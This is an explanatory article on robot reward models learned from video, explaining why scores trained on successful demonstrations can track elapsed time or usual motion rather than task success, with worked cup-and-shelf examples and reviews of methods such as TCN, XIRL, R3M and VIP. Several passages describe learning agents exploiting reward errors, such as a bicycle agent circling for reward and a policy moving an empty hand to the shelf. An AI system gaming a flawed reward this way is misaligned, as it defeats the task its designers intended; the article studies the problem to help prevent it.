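# Robot rewards learned from video that track elapsed time instead of task success

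## How a robot gets its reward from video

A reward model for a robot is a learned function that scores images or video of the robot's behaviour, and the robot practises to raise its score. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the scoring rule by hand for each task. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained neural networks to compute the score, using videos of people or robots doing the task. Nearly all of these videos end in success, so progress on the task rises with elapsed time, and a network can learn to track the time instead of the progress.

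### The vocabulary, with one cup

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next motor command. One attempt by the policy is called an execution, or a "rollout" in many papers. A demonstration is a recording of a person or robot doing the task, usually successfully. After each step, the robot receives a number called the reward. The simplest reward is 1 when the cup comes to rest on the shelf, which ends the execution, and 0 at every other step.

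The policy should collect as much reward as possible over the whole execution, and the quantity that measures this is the return. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definition:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces a reward more the later it comes, and it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end. With γ = 0.99, an arm that shelves the cup on its twentieth step has a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. If it takes a hundred steps, the return is about 0.37. Discounting alone gives a quick success a higher return than a slow one.

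A value function gives the return that a particular policy can expect from each state. The value is high when the robot is holding a cup just above the shelf and zero when the cup is lying broken on the floor. If the policy drops the cup irrecoverably half the time and otherwise needs twenty steps, the value at the start is about 0.41. For a policy that never fails, the value depends only on the number of steps left, so people who work on goal-reaching tasks often treat value as a measure of distance to the goal.

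### Why the reward is hard to write

A hand-written reward for the cup would penalise its distance from the shelf and add a bonus once it stands there with the gripper open. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same formula, with a bowl and a plate, as the conventional design. They object that the effort grows with every task a general-purpose policy takes on. The formula also needs the cup's position. A simulator has this in memory, but a real robot has camera images instead. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe the variables such formulas need as usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable in the physical world. In practice, people usually label the executions by hand, or engineers tune a brittle formula through long trial and error. Lee, Wagenmaker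 and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that both practices hold back reinforcement learning on real robots.

The success-only reward of 1 or 0 takes less design, but an arm that drops the cup a centimetre short of its target gets the same 0 as an arm that never moved. Zhang and colleagues note that this problem is worse in long tasks, where a robot that has just started learning almost never reaches the end and so gets almost no reward to learn from.

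How much worse a success-only reward performs depends on the task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) chose two simulated tasks on which the success-only reward eventually produces a policy that succeeds nearly every time. A learned reward that scored every frame needed only a quarter to a half as much practice to reach that level. The comparison doesn't show what happens on tasks where the robot never starts to learn from the success-only reward.

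In a different comparison, also in simulation, Lee and colleagues trained three versions of a vision-language model (VLM), a large pretrained network that takes images and text and answers in text. Each version judged a video of a whole execution. One predicted success or failure, one predicted task progress as a continuous amount, and one predicted it as a grade from 1 to 5. They then trained policies on each version's output. On three tasks, both progress versions worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, and the learned success version did clearly worse.

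Each execution received a single score for the whole video, so more frequent feedback cannot explain the gain. The experiment suggests that a network learns a useful progress score more easily than a useful success score. But the progress labels came from the simulator, which had access to the true state. Real video has no such labels, so training a progress model on it requires a substitute.

### What video offers

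Human and internet videos are far more abundant than robot demonstrations, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a reward model can use them without action labels. To copy a demonstration directly, a robot needs the motor commands that produced it. A video of a person shelving a cup contains none, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. A reward model only has to score what the camera shows, and the robot then finds its own commands through practice. Liang, Lin and colleagues caution that whether the robot can do what the person did depends on its body, the viewpoint and the physics of contact.

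Two collections that come up often are Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS-100. For *Ego4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) gathered 3,670 hours of video from 931 people who wore head-mounted cameras in 74 places across nine countries. Most of it shows unscripted daily life, such as cooking, cleaning or carpentry. Annotators linked the footage to language by writing 3.85 million sentences, about 13 per minute, describing what the wearer does. EPIC-KITCHENS-100 is smaller and more finely divided. It has 100 hours of video from 45 kitchens, split into 89,977 segments that are each labeled with a verb and a noun, according to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026).

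The third collection, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. It contains more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot, mostly picking things up and putting them down.

Lee and colleagues call Open X-Embodiment "success-heavy", and Liang, Lin and colleagues say the same of it and of two other large robot collections, DROID and BridgeData. Laboratories recorded most of this data for policies to imitate, and failed attempts make poor examples. Nobody filmed the household collections with success in mind, but they presumably also contain few failures, because adults seldom fail at tasks like putting a cup on a shelf in their own kitchens.

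### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Researchers studied how to infer a reward from behaviour before they applied the idea to robot video. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form, which is to extract the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they inferred the reward instead of copying the behaviour because a reward is often a much shorter description. For example, "cup on the shelf" is one condition, while the motor commands that achieve it differ with every starting position.

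Observed behaviour does not determine a unique reward. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Even with these trivial cases excluded, two substantially different rewards can make the same observed behaviour optimal. Videos of the cup moving from the table to the shelf fit a reward for the cup being on the shelf, but they fit rewards for an empty table or for a gripper near the shelf about as well. They also fit a reward that grows with the seconds since the recording began.

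More footage of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays ambiguous even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They prove, for a class of problems that favours some randomness in the policy, that behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Successful recordings from one kitchen offer little of this variety. Real demonstrations are also noisy and sometimes clumsy, which moves them further from the optimal behaviour the theory assumes.

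Most video reward models fit a network to video frames, with training targets taken from the video itself, such as which frame came last or how far into the recording a frame lies. They do not search for a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, as Ng and Russell's problem requires, but the ambiguity in that problem remains. These models aim to be reusable across tasks. Most inverse reinforcement learning needs new demonstrations for each new task, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues note, but one network trained on many tasks, with the instruction as an input, might be able to score attempts at a task that was not in its training data.

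Such a network turns pictures into a score in one of two main ways. Some methods use an embedding, a vector computed from an image or a text so that similar inputs have vectors close together. CLIP, a widely used network trained on pairs of images and captions, places both in the same space, so a photograph of a cup on a shelf should be close to the words "a cup on a shelf". The reward can then be the closeness of the current camera image to a picture or description of the goal. Other methods give the video and the instruction to a VLM and train it to return a number. Zamani and Ziaeetabar find in their survey that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions and unfolding interactions. This is a concern for both kinds of method, because a reward for moving a cup depends on interpreting the action.

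### Adding a score without changing the goal

A designer can use a learned score as the entire reward or add it to the success reward as extra guidance, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when shaping is safe in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The danger is a bonus that the robot can collect repeatedly. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes researchers who were teaching a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

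The remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay only for changes in it. If a step leads from state s to state s', the new reward is

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where r is the task's own reward. This is potential-based shaping. Suppose the cup on the table has a potential of 0.2, the cup in the raised gripper has 0.5, and γ is 0.99. Lifting the cup then earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295. Putting it back costs 0.302, so an arm that lifts and lowers the cup all day gains nothing by it.

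Ng, Harada and Russell prove that r and r' have the same optimal policies for any function Φ of the state. In the sum of the discounted bonuses along an execution that starts in state s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps, each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. They also prove a converse: a bonus that cannot take this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

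Any Φ is safe in this sense, but the choice affects how fast the agent learns. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the shaped problem then becomes easy to learn. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that when the learner keeps its values in a table, shaping with Φ is equivalent to using Φ as its first guess at the value function.

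A network that estimates from video how far the cup task has advanced can supply Φ. Liang, Lin and colleagues list this as the standard way to use a progress score for shaping. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will find that policy quickly, especially when the score is wrong.

### Other uses of the same score

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested their reward model, Robometer, in four uses, including online reinforcement learning, which trains a robot as it practises. In that test, they started with an existing policy for a real-world, single-stage task. At most 45 minutes of practice on Robometer's scores raised the policy's success rate from 20% to 85%. Robometer's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so people only had to reset the scene.

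In offline reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts. On a small arm, with a mix of expert and sloppy demonstrations, Robometer's scores led to an average success rate 2.4 times that of the best alternative. Robometer also filtered unsorted recordings for clips that matched an instruction, and policies trained on those clips succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the best alternative selection.

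The fourth job was detecting failures in 100 recorded executions, 70 of which had failed. Robometer averaged an F1 score of 0.81, and RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.74. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The policy results come from 20 trials each, so the exact multiples are not very reliable, but a rise from 20% to 85% is unlikely to be luck. Robometer's results are evidence that a reward model can do these jobs. Because it learned from both failed and successful executions, they don't show whether successful video alone would have been enough.

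A score can contain more error when it is used to filter recordings than when it is used to train a policy. Liang, Lin and colleagues observe that for filtering, the score only has to put the recordings in the right order. Training needs a more accurate score because the policy keeps changing its behaviour in whatever direction raises the score, even when that leads to states no demonstration showed.

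## Elapsed time, progress, chance of success and completion

Whether a score is accurate depends on what it should measure. A score for frame 40 of a video of a cup being put on a shelf could measure at least four things, and papers on robot rewards use words like "progress" and "value" for more than one of them.

Elapsed time is the number of frames since the video or execution began. In a successful video of T frames, frame t has the time label t/T, which rises steadily to 1. Task progress is how much of the task is done in the current state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance of success is the probability that a particular policy, continuing from the current state, will finish the task before its time runs out. Completion is a yes-or-no measure of whether the task is done now, for example whether the cup is standing on the shelf.

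A counter measures elapsed time, and a person can usually check completion by looking. Chance of success is harder to measure, but someone could estimate it by putting the robot in the same state a hundred times and counting how often it succeeds. There is no such procedure for measuring task progress. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat progress as a hidden quantity that depends on the physical state and that no training algorithm can observe. Zhang and colleagues add that progress can depend on history, because a single image may not show which parts of the task the robot has already done.

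Measuring progress therefore requires a convention. For a benchmark of real robot executions, Liang, Lin and colleagues divided each task into units and wrote a rule for when each unit keeps or loses its credit. The robot loses credit for a cup that has to stay on the shelf if the cup falls off, but it keeps credit for a required action after moving on. They also tried a simpler convention, adding up completed actions without ever removing credit. The two conventions gave different final scores in over a third of the executions.

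### Five cases where the quantities part

| What happens | Elapsed time | Task progress | Chance of success | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pauses with the cup in the air | Rises | Stays level | Stays level until time runs short | No |
| The robot works at half speed | Rises | Rises half as fast | Stays level until time runs short | Comes late |
| The cup slips back onto the table | Rises | Falls | Falls a little if the policy can pick the cup up again, and to zero if it can't | No |
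| The robot shelves the cup, then knocks it off | Rises | Reaches 1, then falls | High, then lower | Yes, then no |
| The robot has to stir a pot twenty times | Rises | Rises with each turn | Roughly level | No, until the last turn |

Pauses distort the time label even when the demonstration succeeds. Suppose one demonstrator shelves the cup in ten frames and has lifted it by frame 6. Another makes the same motions but pauses for ten frames after gripping the cup in frame 3. The lifted cup has the label 6/10 = 0.6 in the first video and 16/20 = 0.8 in the second. During the pause, the label rises from 0.15 to 0.65 while the picture stays the same. Doing everything at half speed doesn't change the labels, because t and T both double. It does affect models that predict the seconds remaining, since the same state is then twice as far from the end.

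When the cup slips, progress falls by an amount that is hard to determine, but the chance of success may hardly change. It can even rise as progress falls, as when a robot puts down a badly gripped cup to take a better hold. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains a reward model on such events, defines what counts as a setback. A stall is an interval in which progress stays about the same. A regression is a loss of something the robot had already achieved, so a failed grasp is a regression only if the robot was holding the object before. Recovery means restoring the lost state, not just moving again. A failed attempt can also keep part of its progress to the end.

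Stirring is difficult for a different reason, because the video frames repeat. *ProgressCompass* (2026) describes the same problem for a robot that must press a button eight times. The frames of each press look nearly identical, and the reward models it tested gave all eight presses about the same value, although true progress rises with each press. On tasks with several steps, telling the models which step was under way cut their error by about four fifths. If the instruction is to stir for thirty seconds, progress is mostly elapsed time, so counting frames is an appropriate way to measure it.

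### The argument against time labels

The case against training a reward on time labels has five premises.

The first premise is that all the training videos show successful attempts. Failures make poor examples to imitate, and Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that they also take up robot time and can be dangerous to record. The premise is slightly too strong, because some recent collections include failures and a video that ends well can go badly in the middle.

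Next, frame t gets the label t/T. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, define the value of frame t in an expert's video as exactly this fraction. The usual training loss is the squared difference between the model's score r_t and the label, summed over the video:

L = Σ (r_t − t/T)²

This is one of two terms in the loss that Tian and colleagues give for ReWiND, a reward model that also trains on artificially spoiled videos. The label is attractive because nobody has to watch the video to produce it.

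The third premise is that elapsed time, the usual motion and task progress advance together in these videos. In *Rank2Reward* (2024), Yang, Tjia and colleagues state this as their key assumption, namely that the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behaviour moves steadily towards the goal. Zhao and colleagues tested how far this holds on 150 real recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth. For each frame, they averaged the time labels of similar-looking frames in other recordings. This average had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, but at 13.4% of frames it fell noticeably over the next 1.7 seconds or so, for example when a grasp slipped and wrinkles came back.

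Nobody labelled the true progress, so 13.4% is the method's own estimate. The method also limits how far it can move a label, which keeps the correlation high. Cloth slips and wrinkles more than a cup does, so the figures may differ for rigid objects. Still, the premise seems to hold well over a whole video and less well from one second to the next.

This leads to the fourth premise, that the training loss cannot distinguish a function of the task state from a function of time or motion. In a successful video cut down to 30 evenly spaced frames, the fifteenth frame is labeled 0.5 whatever it shows. A pure time predictor, whose output depends only on how many frames have passed, therefore gets a loss of zero. The true progress function gets a higher loss because it stays constant during the hesitant demonstrator's pause while the labels rise. On such videos, better training moves a model away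 from true progress if the model has any way to count frames.

A model that takes one frame at a time has no count of the frames that came before. Its squared loss is lowest when it gives each picture the average label of all the frames that look like it, so it would score the lifted cup in the two videos above (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. Averaging removes much of the distortion that individual demonstrators introduce, but it does not determine which part of the picture the score depends on. In successful videos the cup and the gripper rise and travel together, so a function of either one's position fits the labels about equally well. Zhao and colleagues warn that a network may also fit the labels using incidental cues such as texture or the demonstrator's speed.

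The last premise is that a policy in training produces executions in which these quantities diverge. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts real policy failures into stalls, detours and regressions, and in all three the task does not advance as time passes. Such executions are also common. In the benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, which records learned policies on real robots, task progress fell at least once in more than half of the executions.

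Together the premises imply that a model can fit its training videos almost perfectly and still raise its score after the robot has dropped the cup, but not that every such model will. Two functions can give the same scores on all successful videos and different scores on a failure. Which one a network learns depends on its inputs, its pretraining and whatever else is in its training data.

### A dropped cup in ten frames

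In the execution below, the robot lifts the cup by frame 6 and drops it at frame 7, and its empty hand continues to the shelf. The time column gives t/10, the score of a model that tracks only elapsed time. The progress column is based on the assumptions that a smooth execution gains 0.1 per frame and that as much of the task remains after the cup falls as in frame 2. It leaves out the extra distance the hand would have to travel back. Each reward is the frame's score minus the previous frame's score.

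| Frame | What happens | Time label | Task progress | Success | Reward from time | Reward from progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hand sets off towards the cup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | The hand reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | The fingers close | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | The cup leaves the table | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 5 | The cup rises | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
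| 6 | The cup is at shelf height | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 7 | The cup falls back onto the table | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | **+0.1** | **−0.4** |
| 8 | The empty hand moves on | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 9 | The empty hand nears the shelf | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | The hand opens over the shelf | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |

At the drop, the time-following score gives a reward of +0.1 and the progress score gives −0.4. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the earlier shaping example, these rewards become +0.093 and −0.402. The success-only reward is 0 in every frame.

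The size of the penalty depends on the convention. Nie and colleagues, who also use the example of a cup and a shelf, note that it is hard to say how much progress remains after the cup slips. But progress is clearly lower after the drop than just before it, so the sign is negative under any convention.

The time-following rewards for the whole execution add up to 0.9, the same as for a perfect ten-frame execution, so a robot with no other reward would have no reason to prefer shelving the cup. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that the time label rises by H/T over any H frames of a video. A method that credits actions by this rise therefore gives every action in the video the same credit, including letting go of the cup.

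### Counting frames and scoring the usual motion

Two faults can make a model's output match the time column of this table. The model may count frames, which requires an input that contains a sequence or some other sign of position in the video. Or it may score the arm's usual motion or the amount of visual change since the start, which it can do from a single frame.

Ma and colleagues observed frame counting when they asked a VLM to estimate the percentage of a task completed in each frame of a video. When the frames were in their original order, the model tended to return steadily rising percentages for every video, however good or bad the execution was. They suspect that VLMs learn this from training on ordered video, and their method, GVL, shuffles the frames before asking for estimates.

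The clearest measurement comes from *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to predict the seconds left until completion, using more than 7,000 hours of robot and human video. Each input had eight frames, which during training were drawn at irregular intervals and often put out of order. Kendall's τ measured how well the model's scores ranked executions of the same task by quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 a random ranking. The full model reached 0.704, compared with 0.159 for a version trained without shuffling and 0.207 for one trained on evenly spaced frames. Shuffling also teaches the model about backward steps, which may account for part of the first drop, but regular spacing alone removed most of the agreement.

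Huang and colleagues found a subtler version of the same fault, in which a model continues the trend in its earlier predictions without using the new frame. They changed the network so that, during training, it could not use its predictions for other frames when predicting each one. Without that change, the result was 0.611.

None of these measures prevents a model from giving the usual motion a high score even when the task fails. In successful videos, a hand over the shelf always appears late, so a network can learn to score that image highly whether or not there is a cup on the shelf. Liang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and stops with the stain still there. Tian and colleagues recorded a similar failure when a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, while the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. GVL is designed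 to work with shuffled frames, so frame counting is unlikely to explain its rising score.

A pure time predictor gives every action the same reward of +0.1, so the robot gets no guidance. With a score that follows the hand, the robot instead learns the wrong behaviour, because the score rewards moving an empty hand to the shelf more than going back to pick up the cup.

A model that takes single frames cannot count them, but it also cannot tell the third press of a button from the eighth. Giving it the earlier frames lets it distinguish the presses, but also lets it count frames again. Good scores on repetitive tasks are therefore hard to interpret. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on long successful videos in which similar-looking states recur. It cautions that a high score doesn't prove that a model used the history properly, because elapsed time and progress still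 rise together in those videos.

### When time remaining is the right target

Time labels have a serious theoretical defence. Suppose that every step costs the robot 1 until the cup is on the shelf, and that an expert always takes the quickest route. The value of the expert's state at frame t is then

V(s_t) = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−t−1))

which becomes −(T − t) when the discount factor γ is 1. So with a fixed cost per step, the value function is the time remaining with a minus sign. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive this in *TimeRewarder*, where they train a network to predict the time between two frames, and Huang and colleagues justify their own target in the same way. The time label is closely related, since t/T = 1 − (T − t)/T. If all the videos have the same length, it is the expert's value function on a different scale. The optimal value function is also the ideal potential for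 reward shaping, so on these assumptions the time label is close to the best target one could ask for.

The defence can also account for the dropped cup. People use the clock to make the labels, but the network makes its estimate from the image. If it has learned to estimate the time remaining from each state, its estimate rises from 4 frames to 8 when the cup falls back onto the table, even as elapsed time keeps increasing. With the negative of that estimate as the potential and γ = 1, the shaping reward is +1 for each efficient step and −4 for the drop.

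The demonstrators don't have to be perfect. A network trained to predict the time remaining learns the average time that demonstrators needed from states that look alike. This is the value function of the demonstrators' own policy, including their hesitations. But the average covers only the attempts in the data, all of which succeeded. Suppose that gripping the cup by its rim leads to a drop four times out of five, and the laboratory deletes the failures. In the videos that are left, a rim grip is four frames from the end, just like a secure grip. Nothing in the data then shows that the rim grip is riskier, so the time remaining in successful videos can't substitute for the chance of success.

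The defence depends on several conditions, which fail to different degrees. The target is the optimal value function only if demonstrators are efficient, and Liu, Wen and colleagues also assume that each action has a predictable result. Real operators pause, work at different speeds and recover from slips in different ways. With enough data, these differences do limited harm because the errors partly cancel. In the cloth recordings, Zhao and colleagues found a close visual match in another recording for 98% of frames, so a network has many similar states to average over.

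An even pace matters more for t/T than for the seconds remaining. Gu and colleagues point out that time and progress don't always match in long tasks, because some actions are harder than others and people carry them out at different speeds. If a difficult insertion takes up half the video, the time label counts it as half the task. This is correct for a value function, since the insertion does take half the time. It is misleading only if the score is read as the share of the task the robot has done. The labels also depend on the recording stopping when the task is complete. Huang and colleagues had to trim some recordings that continued after the robot had finished.

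The picture must also show which state the robot is in. Liu, Wen and colleagues describe a hand that reaches out to open a drawer and later retraces the same path after placing an object inside. The two moments look alike, but the first is 4 steps from the end and the second is 1, so a model that takes single frames would learn to predict the average, 2.5, for both. They suggest adding earlier frames to the input, which resolves the ambiguity but would also let the model count elapsed steps.

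The most seriously violated condition is that the data must cover the states the robot will reach. Yang and colleagues concede that a function trained only on expert video cannot give a meaningful reward for states outside that video, and that a policy in training will exploit the errors there. Averaging over more successful demonstrations doesn't help, because they hardly ever show an empty hand over the shelf while the cup lies on the table. The correct prediction for that image is at least eight frames remaining, but a network that judges by the position of the hand will predict close to zero.

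## Distance to a goal image as a reward

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed several rewards that score a camera image by how close its embedding is to that of an image of the finished task. None of the networks that produce these embeddings has to predict t/T, but the order of the frames during training determines which images get similar embeddings. An empty hand over the shelf is a particular problem for these rewards because it looks much like the last frame of a successful video.

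These methods have mostly been replaced by newer reward models, such as RoboReward and RynnValue from 2026, which take several frames at once and output a number directly. The older methods are still worth knowing because their published tests show what a network learns when its training signal comes mainly from frame order.

### Following one demonstration by the clock

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring liquids with two smartphones at once. For a frame a from one phone, they took the frame p that the other phone recorded at the same instant, and a frame n from a slightly different moment. They trained the network f so that

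‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where m is a fixed margin. With two cameras, then, training pushes neighbouring moments apart. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the network can separate them only by what changed, such as the tilt of the cup or the level of the liquid. A single-camera version has no simultaneous image to use as p. It takes a frame less than 0.2 seconds away instead and draws n from more than 0.4 seconds away, so it does bring frames that are close in time together.

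The robot then followed a single video of a person pouring. If v_t is the embedding of frame t in that video and w_t the embedding of what the robot's camera shows at step t, the reward is

R_t = −α‖w_t − v_t‖² − β√(c + ‖w_t − v_t‖²)

with constants α, β and c. The squared term dominates when the robot is far off, and the square root keeps the reward sensitive to small errors near the end of learning.

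The subscript t means that each robot frame is compared with the demonstration frame at the same time step. If the robot pauses with the cup in the air, the person in the demonstration soon moves on, and the robot loses reward until it catches up. If the robot drops the cup and goes back for it, it falls behind for the rest of the execution. A time label has the opposite fault, because it rewards the pause.

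After ten rounds of ten attempts, the arm consistently poured most of its beads into the target cup. It did not learn the task with the single-camera embedding, which was trained on the same recordings. Unlike the data used for most later methods, the training data included about 20 minutes of people moving, tipping and spilling cups without pouring properly.

Sermanet and colleagues separately tested what the embedding captured in pouring videos. The two-camera version, trained with the loss above, had an error rate of 7.8% on whether the hand was touching the container and 31.5% on whether the receiving cup contained liquid, where guessing gave 48.4%. Liquid in a clear cup is hard to see, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a reward for pouring has to reflect the result, and the embedding captured that far less accurately than it captured hand contact.

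### Matching frames across different bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) argues that the timetable fits badly when a task can be done at different speeds or in a different order. For example, in its videos of a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task, agents of different shapes pushed three pieces of debris into a zone. A long stick needed 48 frames on average, while a small gripper needed 111.

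XIRL learns which frames correspond across videos without labels. Training takes frame t of one video and compares its embedding with the embedding of every frame in a second video. It averages the second video's embeddings, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then compares that average with the first video's embeddings in the same way and computes the expected frame number μ of the match. The loss is (μ − t)², which is zero when μ equals the starting frame number.

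In the two cup videos from earlier, the cup is at the same height in frame 6 of the quick video and frame 16 of the hesitant one. With a good embedding, frame 6 matches frame 16, which matches back to frame 6. But frames 3 to 13 of the hesitant video all show the same gripped cup, so a round trip that starts at frame 3 returns to their average, frame 8, and the loss is 25. Any incidental difference between those frames, such as a moving shadow, would help the network reduce this loss.

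The reward no longer contains a clock. Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the last frames of all demonstrations to get a goal vector g, and they set

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ is the trained encoder and κ is the average distance at the start of a demonstration. A slow robot gets the same score for the same picture as a fast one.

An encoder that registers only how far the hand has travelled would also pass the round-trip test, at least when all the videos show the same kind of hand. This shortcut is less useful when the videos show different bodies, because a stick and a gripper move differently and what their videos share is the debris going into the zone. In theory, Cao and colleagues also need this kind of variety to narrow down the reward behind observed behaviour. The variety probably helps explain why XIRL's reward worked for bodies absent from the training videos,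 and why some agents learned faster from it than from the true success-only reward.

However, the videos all end in success, and Zakka and colleagues say they rely on the encoder to generalise to other states an agent visits while it learns. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies the same setting with demonstrations that don't always complete the task, and adds human feedback.

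### Time contrast plus a language score

XIRL needs videos of the task it is going to reward. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained one encoder on Ego4D's household video, for use on any task. They took three frames i, j and k in order from one video and a frame x from another, and minimised

−log [ e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,x)) ]

where S is the negative distance between two embeddings. The loss falls when i is closer to j than to the later frame k or the unrelated frame x. If the cup slips back onto the table before frame k, that frame looks like frame i again, yet the loss still favours a large distance between them.

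R3M also has a language score, which is computed from the first frame of a clip, a later frame and a description. Nair and colleagues trained it to be higher for the right description than for a wrong one and to rise through the clip, so a later frame should score higher than an earlier one whatever happened in between.

R3M is an image encoder built for robots that imitate demonstrations, and in that use it beat CLIP by more than 10% on average over 12 simulated tasks. The R3M paper did not propose the language score as a reward for new behaviour. Later researchers tried it as one, and the result is one of the clearest cases of a reward that tracks a by-product of elapsed time.

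### VIP: a cost for every frame before the goal

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, designed their encoder, VIP, from the start to supply rewards. They used the same type of network as R3M and the same Ego4D clips, about 72,000 with 10 to 150 frames each, so differences between the two encoders mostly reflect the training objective.

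For each clip, or any stretch cut from one, the last frame g serves as the goal. Let d(o) be the distance between the embeddings of frame o and of g, let o₀ be the first frame, and let o and o' be two consecutive frames in between. The loss is

L = (1 − γ) · E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o') − d(o))]

where E is an average over the training data. The final equation in the VIP paper has the signs of d(o) and d(o') reversed, but the published code and the later LIV paper both use this form.

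- **(1 − γ) · E[d(o₀)]** brings the first frame of a clip closer to its last. By itself it would give every frame the same embedding.
- **1** is the cost of a step. The assumed reward is −1 at every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal.
- **γd(o')** is the distance that remains after the step, slightly discounted.
- **−d(o)** compares that total with the distance of the current frame. The exponent is zero when d(o) = 1 + γd(o') and positive when frame o lies closer to the goal than that.
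- **log E[exp(…)]** averages over all the steps and gives the largest violations the most weight.

The loss thus favours short distances overall but requires each frame to lie about one step further from the goal than the next. If V is the negative of the distance, its ideal value k frames before the goal is the same sum as in the defence of time labels:

V_k = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

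Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.98. The ideal value is then about −31.8 at 50 frames from the end, −9.1 at 10 frames and −1 at the last frame before the goal. Discounting keeps the value above −50, so frames far from the goal have similar values. The formula depends only on γ and the number of frames left, k, and not on the objects in the scene.

Because k counts frames, the result depends on the camera's frame rate. Doubling the frame rate puts a moment that was 50 frames from the end 100 frames from it, and changes its ideal value from −31.8 to −43.4. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew (2025) criticises time-contrastive rewards for this sensitivity and for assuming that distance is symmetric. VIP makes the same assumption. A cup can break in a single step, so a symmetric distance also puts the broken cup one step away from being whole. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be false but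 saw no harm from it in their tests.

To reward a robot, VIP pays for the reduction in distance:

R = d(o_t) − d(o_{t+1})

The encoder takes one image at a time, so it can't count frames. A robot that stands still gets no reward, and a robot that backs away loses the reward it had gained. Over a whole execution, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. Ma and colleagues also write this reward as a small reward for being near the goal plus a potential-based shaping term. The shaping theorem then guarantees that the optimal policy is the one that is best at getting near the goal image in the embedding. That policy puts the cup on the shelf only if the embedding represents the cup.

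### Can separate videos reveal the best route?

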